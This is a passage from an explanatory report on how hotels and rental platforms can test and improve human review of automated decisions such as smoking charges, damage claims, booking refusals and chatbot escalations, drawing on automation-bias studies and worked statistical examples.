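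Rest has also promoted the sensor as a source of income. According to *Hotels Have A Sneaky New Fee* (2025), on the travel blog Your Mileage May Vary, Rest's website advertised a possible 84-fold rise in revenue from smoking fees. This could mean that hotels used to miss almost every smoker, that they now charge people who never smoked, or both. A hotel that keeps the fee has no financial incentive to find out which.

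Other guests have disputed readings from times when they say they were out. Consumers' Checkbook reports that a guest at the M Social hotel in Times Square received a document that dated the smoking to a time when the room was empty. It also describes a travel reporter who suspected a hair dryer had caused his $500 charge at a Hyatt property in Rhode Island.

These cases don't show how often the sensors are wrong, because people who smoked and paid have no reason to write to a columnist. Couch-Friedman's theory that hair products and heat cause false alarms fits many of her cases, but she didn't test it. She also suspects that some guests pay for smoke from a neighbour's room.

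#### What an inspection adds

Suppose 10,000 guests stay in a hotel and 50 of them smoke in their rooms. A sensor detects 95% of the smokers and gives a false alarm for 0.5% of the other guests. It will flag about 47 smokers and 50 innocent guests. If the hotel charges everyone flagged, about half of the charges will be wrong, even though the sensor seems accurate.

Now suppose a housekeeper visits each flagged room soon after the alert. She smells smoke or finds ash in 90% of the rooms where someone smoked, and thinks she smells smoke in 5% of the others. If the hotel charges only when she confirms the alert, it charges about 43 smokers and two or three innocent guests. All of these rates are invented, but even a much less reliable second check would help, as long as its errors have different causes from the sensor's.

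For the same reason, the manager should ask the housekeeper to report anything unusual in the room without telling her about the alert. If she expects smoke, she is more likely to smell it. She also has to go quickly, because opening a window or cleaning the room can remove evidence for or against the guest.

Medical records can show that a guest doesn't smoke, but they can't rule out that a visitor did. No one should have to disclose a cancer diagnosis to get $396 back. The hotel already has a door lock log, which can show whether anyone entered the room before the alert.

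### A damage claim based on photographs

In 2025 a woman from London left a Manhattan flat seven weeks into a planned stay of two and a half months. The host claimed $16,000 for damage, including a cracked coffee table and a stained mattress. Fox Business' *Airbnb apologizes after 'superhost' allegedly used AI-doctored photos*, which draws on a Guardian report, says Airbnb reviewed the photos and told her to pay more than $7,000.

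The guest denied the damage and offered testimony from someone who had been with her at checkout. She also pointed out that the same table differed between photographs in ways it wouldn't if the pictures were genuine. Airbnb did not accept her appeal until days after the Guardian questioned the company. It eventually refunded the whole booking.

Airbnb told Fox Business that her experience "fell below our usual high standards", that it had acted against the host and that it was reviewing how staff had handled the case. Airbnb's quoted statement doesn't confirm that anyone altered the images, so this remains the guest's allegation. Airbnb also removed the host's negative review of her, according to Vice.

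People had reviewed the claim from the start. As Airbnb described the process in 2024, support staff look at the host's evidence and the guest's response, decide whether the guest is responsible and whether the amount is reasonable, then give the guest a chance to pay or appeal before charging them. That process failed in the New York case because the reviewer either didn't compare the photos or believed them anyway. Human review doesn't help much if the reviewer assumes the photos are genuine.

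For a large claim, the reviewer should ask the host for the original image files, a new video of the damaged object from several sides, and photos from before the guest arrived. All of these can be faked, but altering several pictures consistently is harder than altering one. The reviewer should also ask when the host first noticed the damage, because another guest may have stayed in between.

The amount charged needs a separate check. *How your holiday rental could charge you £500 for damages*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, describes a guest whose bed frame broke at a Sykes cottage in Wales. Sykes kept his £400 deposit and asked for £38 more, although the owner had replaced a simple wooden bed with an upholstered one. Sykes refunded the deposit after Which? got in touch.

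Honest hosts often have trouble proving who damaged their property, and rejecting every claim that lacks perfect evidence would leave them paying for damage caused by guests. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the guest should get the benefit of the doubt, because the host or platform is asking for money and can often insure against the loss.

### Designing an appeal a guest can use

A guest should hear about a problem while she can still gather evidence. If the hotel rings her room ten minutes after a smoke alert, she can show a manager the flat iron that may have set it off, but two days later she can only describe it. The notice should state what the company believes happened, what it plans to do, how she can reply and by when.

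The reason has to be specific enough for the guest to answer. If the funeral guest is told "You asked for a whole house for one Saturday night, close to your home, and your account has no past stays," she might send the funeral notice or ask the host to confirm that they have spoken. "Your booking didn't meet our safety standards" doesn't tell her what evidence would help.

She should also see the evidence. For a smoking charge, that means the time of the reading, the data around it, the inspection notes and any photographs. For a damage claim, she should see every picture the host sent, since the London guest found the inconsistencies only by comparing them. The company may need to hide another person's name or address, but it can usually still share the rest of the file.

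Someone who didn't make the first decision should hear the appeal. Like any reviewer, she should see the evidence before she sees the existing decision. She also needs the power to release the booking or return the money herself, because if she has to ask the fraud team for permission, that team is deciding the appeal.

#### Deadlines that match the harm

The time limit should depend on when the guest will suffer a loss that nobody can reverse. The table gives possible limits.

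| Outcome | What the company does while it waits | A person answers within | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a booking for tonight | Holds the room and the price | 15 minutes | Applies a default set in advance and helps her find another room |
| Refusal of a booking next month | Holds the price | One day | Accepts the booking with a deposit |
| Failed identity check at the door | Lets her wait somewhere safe | Five minutes | Rings the duty manager |
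| Account ban | Blocks new bookings but keeps existing ones, unless someone is in danger | Two days | Lifts the block, with the same exception |
| Smoking or damage charge | Takes no money | Seven days after her reply | Drops the charge |

A guest refused a room for tonight needs an answer within minutes, like the traveller stranded at the airport. Providing one seems affordable for a company of Airbnb's size, though large platforms may object that they get too many appeals. If all 20,000 people in Airbnb's July 4 figure had appealed and each case had taken four minutes, reviewers would have needed about 1,333 hours. Spread evenly over four days, that is 14 people on duty around the clock. Appeals would come in bursts, but many of the refusals were probably for bookings made days or weeks ahead, and those appeals could wait.

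A charge can wait until a person has reviewed it, and there is rarely a good reason to take the money first. Waiting carries some risk, because the guest may cancel her card or the hotel's hold on it may expire. Suppose a hotel has 100 smoking charges of $300 and can't collect five of them because of the delay, which costs it $1,500. If only ten of the 100 guests were innocent, charging everyone immediately would have taken $3,000 from people who owed nothing, and some of them would never have got it back.

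Which? reports that 40% of its members who said a holiday rental had falsely accused them of damage ended up paying anyway. These are the members' own accounts, but they suggest that many people pay charges they believe are wrong. Airbnb's terms allow it to charge a guest's payment method up to $500 after giving her an opportunity to respond. Silence shouldn't count as agreement if the notice went to an old email address, so the company should try at least one other way of reaching her.

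#### Correcting the other records

Refunding a wrongful charge corrects only one of the records the mistake created. The charge can also leave a note on the guest's profile or a bad review from the host, and it can lead the screening software to refuse her next booking, as in the earlier example of the faulty smoke sensor.

The reviewer should therefore have a list of every system that received the original decision, and the case should stay open until each one has been corrected or someone has recorded why it can't be. In the New York case, removing the host's review mattered because other hosts might have read it. If the hotel shared the guest's details with an outside fraud vendor, it has to send the vendor the correction too. The hotel should also correct the guest's label in the data it uses to train or adjust its software, so that the system doesn't keep learning to associate similar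 guests with smoking.

Finally, someone should check whether other guests have had the same problem. If a sensor in room 412 has produced three disputed alerts in a month while the sensors in the neighboring rooms have produced none, the hotel should test the sensor and reopen the earlier charges.

### Whether reasons help fraudsters

Companies often refuse to explain a flag because a dishonest guest could use the explanation to get around the check. The worry is reasonable, since someone who learns that the system blocks one-night bookings for whole houses can book two nights and still hold a party.

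But dishonest guests can already learn a lot by trying again with different dates or another account, as the convention group did without any bad intent. Airbnb also publishes some of the signals its screening system uses. *Anti-party defenses for New Year’s Eve rolled out around the world* mentions the length of the trip and the type of listing, and reports that the system deterred nearly 74,000 people on one New Year's Eve. Airbnb evidently thinks the system still works when people know this much about it.

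Secrecy also mostly affects innocent guests. In the example with 2,088 flagged guests, an explanation would reach 1,998 innocent guests and 90 others. If half of the innocent guests used it to get their bookings back and a third of the others used it to get round the system, 999 innocent guests would benefit and 30 bad bookings would get through. Again, whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a bad booking, but the company should do the calculation before it decides to explain nothing.

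A company can reduce the risk by telling guests which facts counted against them without revealing exact thresholds or weights. "Your account is new and the house is close to your home" is useful to an honest guest even if she doesn't know that the limit is 25 miles. The company should then ask for evidence that is easy for her to provide but hard to fake, such as a video call with the host.

The company should keep some fraud signals secret from guests. If the software recognises a device that someone used with 40 stolen cards, telling the device's owner this would help them avoid detection by switching to another one. The company can say that it found a serious payment risk, offer another way to prove identity or pay, and give the full reason to the internal reviewer. Data protection law may still entitle the guest to more of an explanation, so this exception should be narrow.

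The objection barely applies to charges after a stay. Telling a guest that they are accused of smoking at 21:14, or showing them a photograph of a table they allegedly cracked, doesn't teach them a useful trick or let them change what happened.

### What reversal rates can show

Platforms in the EU publish how often they reverse decisions about users' content and listings. Airbnb (2025) reported 5,668 complaints between 17 February and 31 December 2024, and reversed 2,338 of the restrictions or suspensions, about 41%. The median decision took two to three days. Many of the complaints concerned listings that Airbnb considered inauthentic. The figures don't cover refused bookings, smoking charges or damage claims.

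The European Commission reported in February 2026 that online platforms had together reversed 30% of 165 million decisions that users had appealed internally under the Digital Services Act. In the blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard used official data for the second half of 2025 and found reversal rates on individual large platforms ranging from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. The comparison doesn't show that YouTube's first decisions were better, because the platforms define complaints differently and disputes over a withdrawn product have little in common with disputes over a video.

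Independent reviewers tend to reverse decisions more often. Maynard calculates that outside bodies ruled against the platforms in 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes they decided in the same period. The *Transparency Report* (2025) from Appeals Centre Europe, one of those bodies, gives a reversal rate of around two-thirds for decisions on restricted goods and services where it could review the content. People who take a dispute to an outside body may have unusually strong cases, so these rates can't be applied to everyone who gave up earlier.

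A low reversal rate doesn't show that the original decisions were right. Suppose the company refuses all 2,088 flagged bookings from the earlier example, and only 100 guests appeal, all of them innocent. If a reviewer looks at the same signals as the software and upholds 90 of the refusals, the company can report that it reversed just 10% of appeals, or 0.5% of all refusals, even though 96% of the refusals were wrong.

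The rate may also be low for good reasons. According to Maynard, YouTube issued about 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in that half-year, which suggests it receives many appeals with no merit. A high rate is also ambiguous, because it can come from careless first decisions, a generous appeal process or guests who appeal only when they have strong evidence.

Tincher's smoking charge would have counted as correct for four months, because the first manager had upheld it and the card issuer had agreed. If Tincher had stopped disputing it then, the hotel's figures would have included him as another smoker whose complaint failed.

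## Testing whether the oversight works

The hotel's paperwork alone would have made the review of Tincher's smoking charge look successful. Testing whether reviewers catch mistakes requires giving them cases with known answers or comparing outcomes with and without review. Researchers have often done this in hiring, lending and medicine, but rarely in hotels.

### Accepting wrong outputs and rejecting right ones

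Automation bias, the over-reliance on automation that overseers should be aware of under the AI Act, leads to two kinds of mistake. A duty manager might approve a smoking charge because the sensor report looks conclusive, even though the housekeeper found no sign of smoke. She might also ignore a chat message about a broken heater because the software raised no alert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both kinds of mistake in older, non-AI automation, and adds that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

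The opposite mistake, often called *algorithm aversion*, is to reject correct output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that false alarms are a common cause of people giving up on automation. After 20 false smoke alerts, the manager may dismiss a correct one.

A test has to count both mistakes, because a reviewer who rejects everything will never approve a wrong charge.

### An experiment in hiring and lending

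The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop software from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 people did sums for five minutes and decided how much borrowed money to pay back. The researchers used the results to train software that recommended whom to hire or lend to. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality, while a "generic" version included them and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

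Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between 12 pairs of these applicants. 460 worked without software, 474 had the fair version and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told those with software which version they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

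The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory version as the fair one. Without software, they favoured women. The fair version removed this preference, while the generic version led them to favour men and discriminate against Italians.

Yet the people using the software didn't follow it blindly. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more than colleagues without the software, although most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the result algorithm aversion, not automation bias. A hotel can't treat a high override rate as proof of good oversight, because reviewers can reject nearly half of the software's advice and still pick up its bias from the rest.

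The choices were artificial because participants saw six facts about each applicant and never met them. People may also follow biased advice more closely in other settings. In a University of Washington experiment, participants choosing candidates to interview mirrored the biased suggestions they saw, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

The Joint Research Centre also interviewed 13 of its participants. They tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted guidance on when to override the software and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. People who review refused bookings also lack this feedback.

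### When adding a person makes decisions worse

Earlier evidence suggested that a person and software together do not necessarily do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, software alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

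One experiment asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The software alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the software's answer 69%. Adding a person to the software therefore gave four fewer correct answers per 100 reviews. When the same researchers repeated the experiment with pictures of birds, the software again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help.

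The other experiments showed a similar pattern, with gains where people were better than the software and losses where the software was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the software. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people also need a chance to learn how to work with an AI, for example through feedback.

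In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the software's output, so the result applies most directly to human-in-the-loop approval. It is weaker evidence about escalation, in which the software settles some cases and passes others to staff, because only three of the experiments divided the work in advance. Many approval steps also serve purposes other than accuracy, such as giving a guest the chance to explain herself.

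### Planted errors in medicine

Some newer medical studies planted errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, each diagnosed six invented patients. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

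Half of the doctors received recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for doctors whose recommendations had none, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. The doctors had been trained and were free to choose whether to use the AI, but the errors still lowered their scores.

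Experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by a wrong automated suggestion, but many still are. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

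Other studies found much smaller effects. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts made 560 assessments with AI support and changed their first judgment to match the AI in only 67. Of those changes, 29 were right and 38 were wrong, so experts made a wrong change in about 7% of all assessments. That share stayed about the same under time pressure, but the errors became more severe.

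Differences in participants and tasks may explain much of why some studies find automation bias and others don't. Among the studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found it and four didn't. All four that didn't find it tested experts on tasks that suited their work, while five of the nine that did used paid online participants who had no stake in the answer. A duty manager who knows her hotel may therefore do better than some experiments suggest. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that research on oversight consists mostly of theory and artificial checking tasks, so there is little evidence about what people do at work.

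### Ben Green's objection

A rule that requires human review may make matters worse if reviewers miss many errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a survey of 41 policies, Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty software without fixing it.

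For example, a hotel group might reject fraud software that turns away too many honest guests, but buy it once the vendor adds an "approve" button for the night manager. The button doesn't make the software more accurate. When the software refuses the wrong person, the vendor and head office can both blame the manager, who may have had little chance of catching the error. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green as saying that people who review online platforms' decisions often have a tight schedule and many cases.

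Green proposes moving the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then obtain public approval.

Poor results from badly designed oversight don't rule out better designs. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can create an illusion of control, but they define effective oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which a hotel can test. They also describe less demanding goals than having the person and the software together outperform either one alone. The person may only need to take over when the software reaches its limits, or to catch some of its errors.

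Some evidence suggests that design matters. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, calculated from the ratings of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light gave doctors a second source of evidence, much as an inspection does for a smoking charge. The trial doesn't show how doctors would do if the light were usually wrong.

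Other designs have helped less. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new screen for checking an AI agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. A hotel that only asked its reviewers whether they liked that screen could wrongly conclude that it made them more accurate.

Green is right that a hotel shouldn't count a human reviewer as a safeguard until it has evidence that the reviewer improves outcomes. But the evidence doesn't support removing reviewers everywhere, especially in cases where they know something the software doesn't. The hotel can identify those cases with a few fairly cheap tests.

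### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a mistake the hotel deliberately puts into a reviewer's queue. Suppose a manager mixes 100 test files into 1,000 real refund reviews over a month. The software's recommendation is wrong in 40 of the test files and right in the other 60.

| | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 26 of 40 (65%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
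| Bruno | 36 of 40 (90%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |

Bruno catches more errors, but mainly because he rejects more of everything. If 50 of the 1,000 real recommendations are wrong, Ana would catch about 33 and reject 95 correct recommendations, while Bruno would catch 45 and reject 475. The results are also rough, because Ana's 26 out of 40 is consistent with a true rate between about 50% and 78%.

Test files should make up a small part of reviewers' work. Here they raise the share of wrong recommendations from 5% to about 8%, so reviewers have little reason to become unusually alert. Staff should know that the hotel runs such tests, but not which files are invented. The system must stop each test decision before it reaches a real guest or bank.

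If Ana misses an error, the manager should find out whether the evidence was on her screen, whether she noticed it and whether she understood it. These questions correspond to the conditions for monitoring that Gaube and colleagues describe. Each failure needs a different remedy. For example, training won't help if the housekeeper's photographs never reached Ana.

The same method can test reviewers for bias. A manager can submit two copies of a refund request a week apart, changing only the guest's name. If, over 50 such pairs, reviewers refund Mr Schmidt more often than Mr Okafor, the hotel has found a problem it couldn't have seen in any single file.

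### Test guests who ask for a person

Testers should also pose as guests and try to reach staff through every channel and in every language the hotel offers, at different hours. They shouldn't always type "agent", since a polite message such as "could somebody call me, please?" is a better test.

Suppose testers try to reach a person 120 times, 30 in each quarter of the day, and succeed within three minutes 114 times, or 95% of the time. But if all six failures happened between midnight and 6 a.m., one in five attempts during those hours failed. The testers should also note whether the person could see the earlier conversation and do what the guest needed, such as move her to another room.

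Emergencies need many more tests, most of them run on a copy of the system that sends its alerts to a test phone. As with the gas leak reports, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1% after 300 tests without a miss, because software with that rate has a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 5%, of passing them all. The hotel would need about 3,000 tests without a miss to lower that limit to 0.1%.

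Even those figures are reliable only if guests write the way the testers do, so the tests should include paraphrases as well as obvious words such as "fire". The hotel should also run a few drills with the real alert to check that the night receptionist hears it and knows where to go.

### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another person decides a case without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, people are less likely to over-rely on software when they decide before seeing its recommendation.

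Suppose the hotel picks 100 approved booking refusals at random, and the second reviewer would have accepted 14 of the guests. A third person reads both sets of reasons and agrees with the second reviewer about nine of the 14. The hotel can then estimate that about 9% of its approved refusals are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 16%. Unlike the reversal rate on appeals, this estimate includes guests who never complained.

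It will still be too low if both reviewers rely on the same faulty evidence, as Tincher's did, so some of the cases should go to someone who can collect new evidence.

### Comparing outcomes with and without a person

None of these tests shows whether the hotel would do better without the reviewer. To find out, it can run the kind of comparison that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. Suppose three managers agree on the right answer to 300 old refund requests, 250 routine and 50 unusual. The hotel then tries several arrangements on the same requests, using staff who haven't seen them before.

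| Who decides | Routine cases right | Unusual cases right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 225 | 30 | 255 (85%) |
| Staff alone | 200 | 40 | 240 (80%) |
| Staff, after seeing the software's answer | 215 | 41 | 256 (85%) |
| Software for routine cases, staff with its answer for unusual ones | 225 | 41 | 266 (89%) |

Having staff approve every decision gains one correct answer in 300, while sending them only the unusual cases gains eleven and saves them from reading 250 files. Because the test included only 50 unusual cases, the hotel should repeat it before relying on the exact figures.

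A hotel can't learn from old files how guests react, so it should also run a live trial on decisions that either a person or the software could acceptably settle. For example, it could randomly send half of its disputed late checkout refusals to a person, let the software settle the rest, and compare the cost, the complaints and whether guests got what they were owed. The hotel shouldn't withhold a review that the law requires, or experiment with emergencies.

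Simply comparing escalated chats with the others would be misleading because the escalated ones are usually harder. This problem also complicated the Alibaba results.

### Auditing 10,900 chats

An audit of real conversations can estimate how often the chatbot should have escalated and didn't. Suppose a hotel group's chatbot handled 10,900 chats in a month and escalated 900 of them. Staff read all 900 and decide that 700 needed a person.

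The other 10,000 chats are too many to read, so the group reads a random sample of 400, which takes about 27 hours at four minutes each. The readers find 12 chats, or 3%, that should have gone to a person. At that rate, there would be about 300 missed escalations in all 10,000 chats.

| | Needed a person | Didn't need one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 700 | 200 | 900 |
| Not escalated | About 300 | About 9,700 | 10,000 |
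| Total | About 1,000 | About 9,900 | 10,900 |

Of the 900 escalations, 700 were necessary, so precision is 78%. About 1,000 cases needed escalation, so recall is roughly 70%, meaning that about three in ten guests who needed a person didn't get one.

Finding 12 cases in 400 is consistent with a true rate between about 1.7% and 5.2%, so the chatbot may have missed between 170 and 520 escalations. Its recall could therefore be between 57% and 80%.

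This also makes it hard to confirm an improvement. If the group changes its triggers and finds six missed escalations in next month's 400 chats, down from 12, the drop could easily be due to chance. The group should look at several months together or read more chats.

The result depends on what counts as needing a person, so the group should write down a definition based on its own escalation rules before anyone starts reading. Two people should read each chat separately. The sample must include chats that the guest abandoned, because many missed escalations end that way.

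Missed escalations also differ in severity. Suppose 11 of the 12 involve refunds and late checkouts, and the other involves a guest who couldn't get into her room. One lockout in 400 suggests about 25 in the month, but the true number could be from about four to 140. Random sampling is a poor way to measure rare and serious failures, so the group also needs emergency tests. It could also read every chat that started after midnight, as long as it reports those separately from the random sample.

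A language model could read all 10,000 chats, but it isn't a reliable auditor by itself. Mazza and Levi report that reasoning models changed a substantial share of their verdicts when they judged the same material again. The group can use a model to find suspicious chats for staff to read, and still base its estimate on the random sample read by people.

### Figures that improve while oversight gets worse

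The containment rate in this audit is about 92%, because 10,000 of the 10,900 chats ended without a person. If the group hid the "Talk to a person" button and escalations fell from 900 to 600, containment would rise to about 94%. But if the lost escalations were as likely to be necessary as the rest, the chatbot would miss about 533 guests who needed a person, and recall would fall from 70% to 47%.

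The approval rate, the share of the software's recommendations that reviewers accept, can also be misleading. A reviewer who gets 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and catches 40 errors has an approval rate of 96%. If her workload doubles and she catches only five errors per 1,000, her approval rate rises to 99.5%. Better software could produce the same rise, and only seeded errors or blind reviews can distinguish better software from weaker review. A manager who praises a high approval rate may be encouraging less careful review, as Robodebt's volume targets did.

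Average satisfaction scores can rise because unhappy guests stop leaving ratings. Suppose 900 guests with simple questions give the chatbot an average of 4.6 out of 5, and 100 with serious problems give it an average of 2. The overall average is 4.34. If staff then become harder to reach, 80 of those 100 may leave without rating anything, while the other 20 give an average of 1.5. The overall average rises to 4.53, although no guest with a serious problem is better off.

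A hotel can keep collecting these figures, but it should report containment alongside recall, and approval alongside the share of seeded errors caught. It should also report satisfaction separately for guests with serious problems, including how many of them answered.

### Records to keep

A hotel can't run most of these tests without good records. The table lists the main ones.

| Record | What the hotel can check with it |
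|---|---|
| The software's version, settings, input and output | Whether errors began after an update |
| The trigger, and when the guest asked for help | Missed and late escalations |
| When a person opened the case and when she decided | Waiting times, and reviews too quick to be real |
| The evidence on her screen | Whether she could have noticed the error |
| Her decision and reason, including when she agreed | Her pattern of overrides, and whether it differs between groups of guests |
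| What the guest received in the end | Whether an override took effect |
| Later appeals, repeat contacts and corrections | Decisions that looked right at first |
| Test results, including failures, and what changed afterwards | Whether a repair worked |

Reviewers should see some of this too. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, as well as monitoring outcomes continuously. Ana would probably learn more from a monthly note showing the 14 seeded errors she missed than from another training course.

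### When to withdraw an automated function

The hotel should decide which results are unacceptable before it sees any. Otherwise, a manager who has spent a year introducing the software will find it easy to explain away a bad result. Withdrawing a function means the software stops issuing a particular outcome by itself, while the rest of the system can usually continue. The limits below are examples, and a hotel should adjust them to the harm involved.

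| Result | What the hotel should do |
|---|---|
| The chatbot misses an emergency, in a test or in real use | Send messages from guests in the building to staff until the cause is clear and the chatbot passes a new set of tests |
| A guest asks for a person and the software refuses | Stop the chatbot on that channel until the request works |
| Reviewers catch fewer than half of the seeded errors | Stop counting approval as a safeguard, and have staff decide those cases without a recommendation |
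| Blind review finds that more than 5% of approved refusals are wrong | End automated refusals for that kind of booking |
| Errors or overrides fall mainly on one nationality or on disabled guests | Suspend the function at once and reopen past cases |
| The hotel can't reconstruct how it reached a decision | Suspend the function until the records are complete |
| Nobody on a shift has the time or authority to intervene | Switch the function off during that shift |

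A hotel group that withdraws an automated system needs enough staff to take over its work. If it switches off automated refusals on a Friday afternoon and nobody is free to review flagged bookings, guests will wait in a queue. The hotel should practise the change in a quiet week.

A test can also show that the person makes decisions worse, as with the fake hotel reviews. If the law doesn't require the person's approval and guests lose nothing without it, the hotel should remove that step and use the staff time elsewhere.

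Someone other than the manager who bought the software should have the authority to withdraw it. That person needs to be reachable at night, because if the software misses a gas leak at 2 a.m., the decision to withdraw it can't be left until a meeting on Monday.
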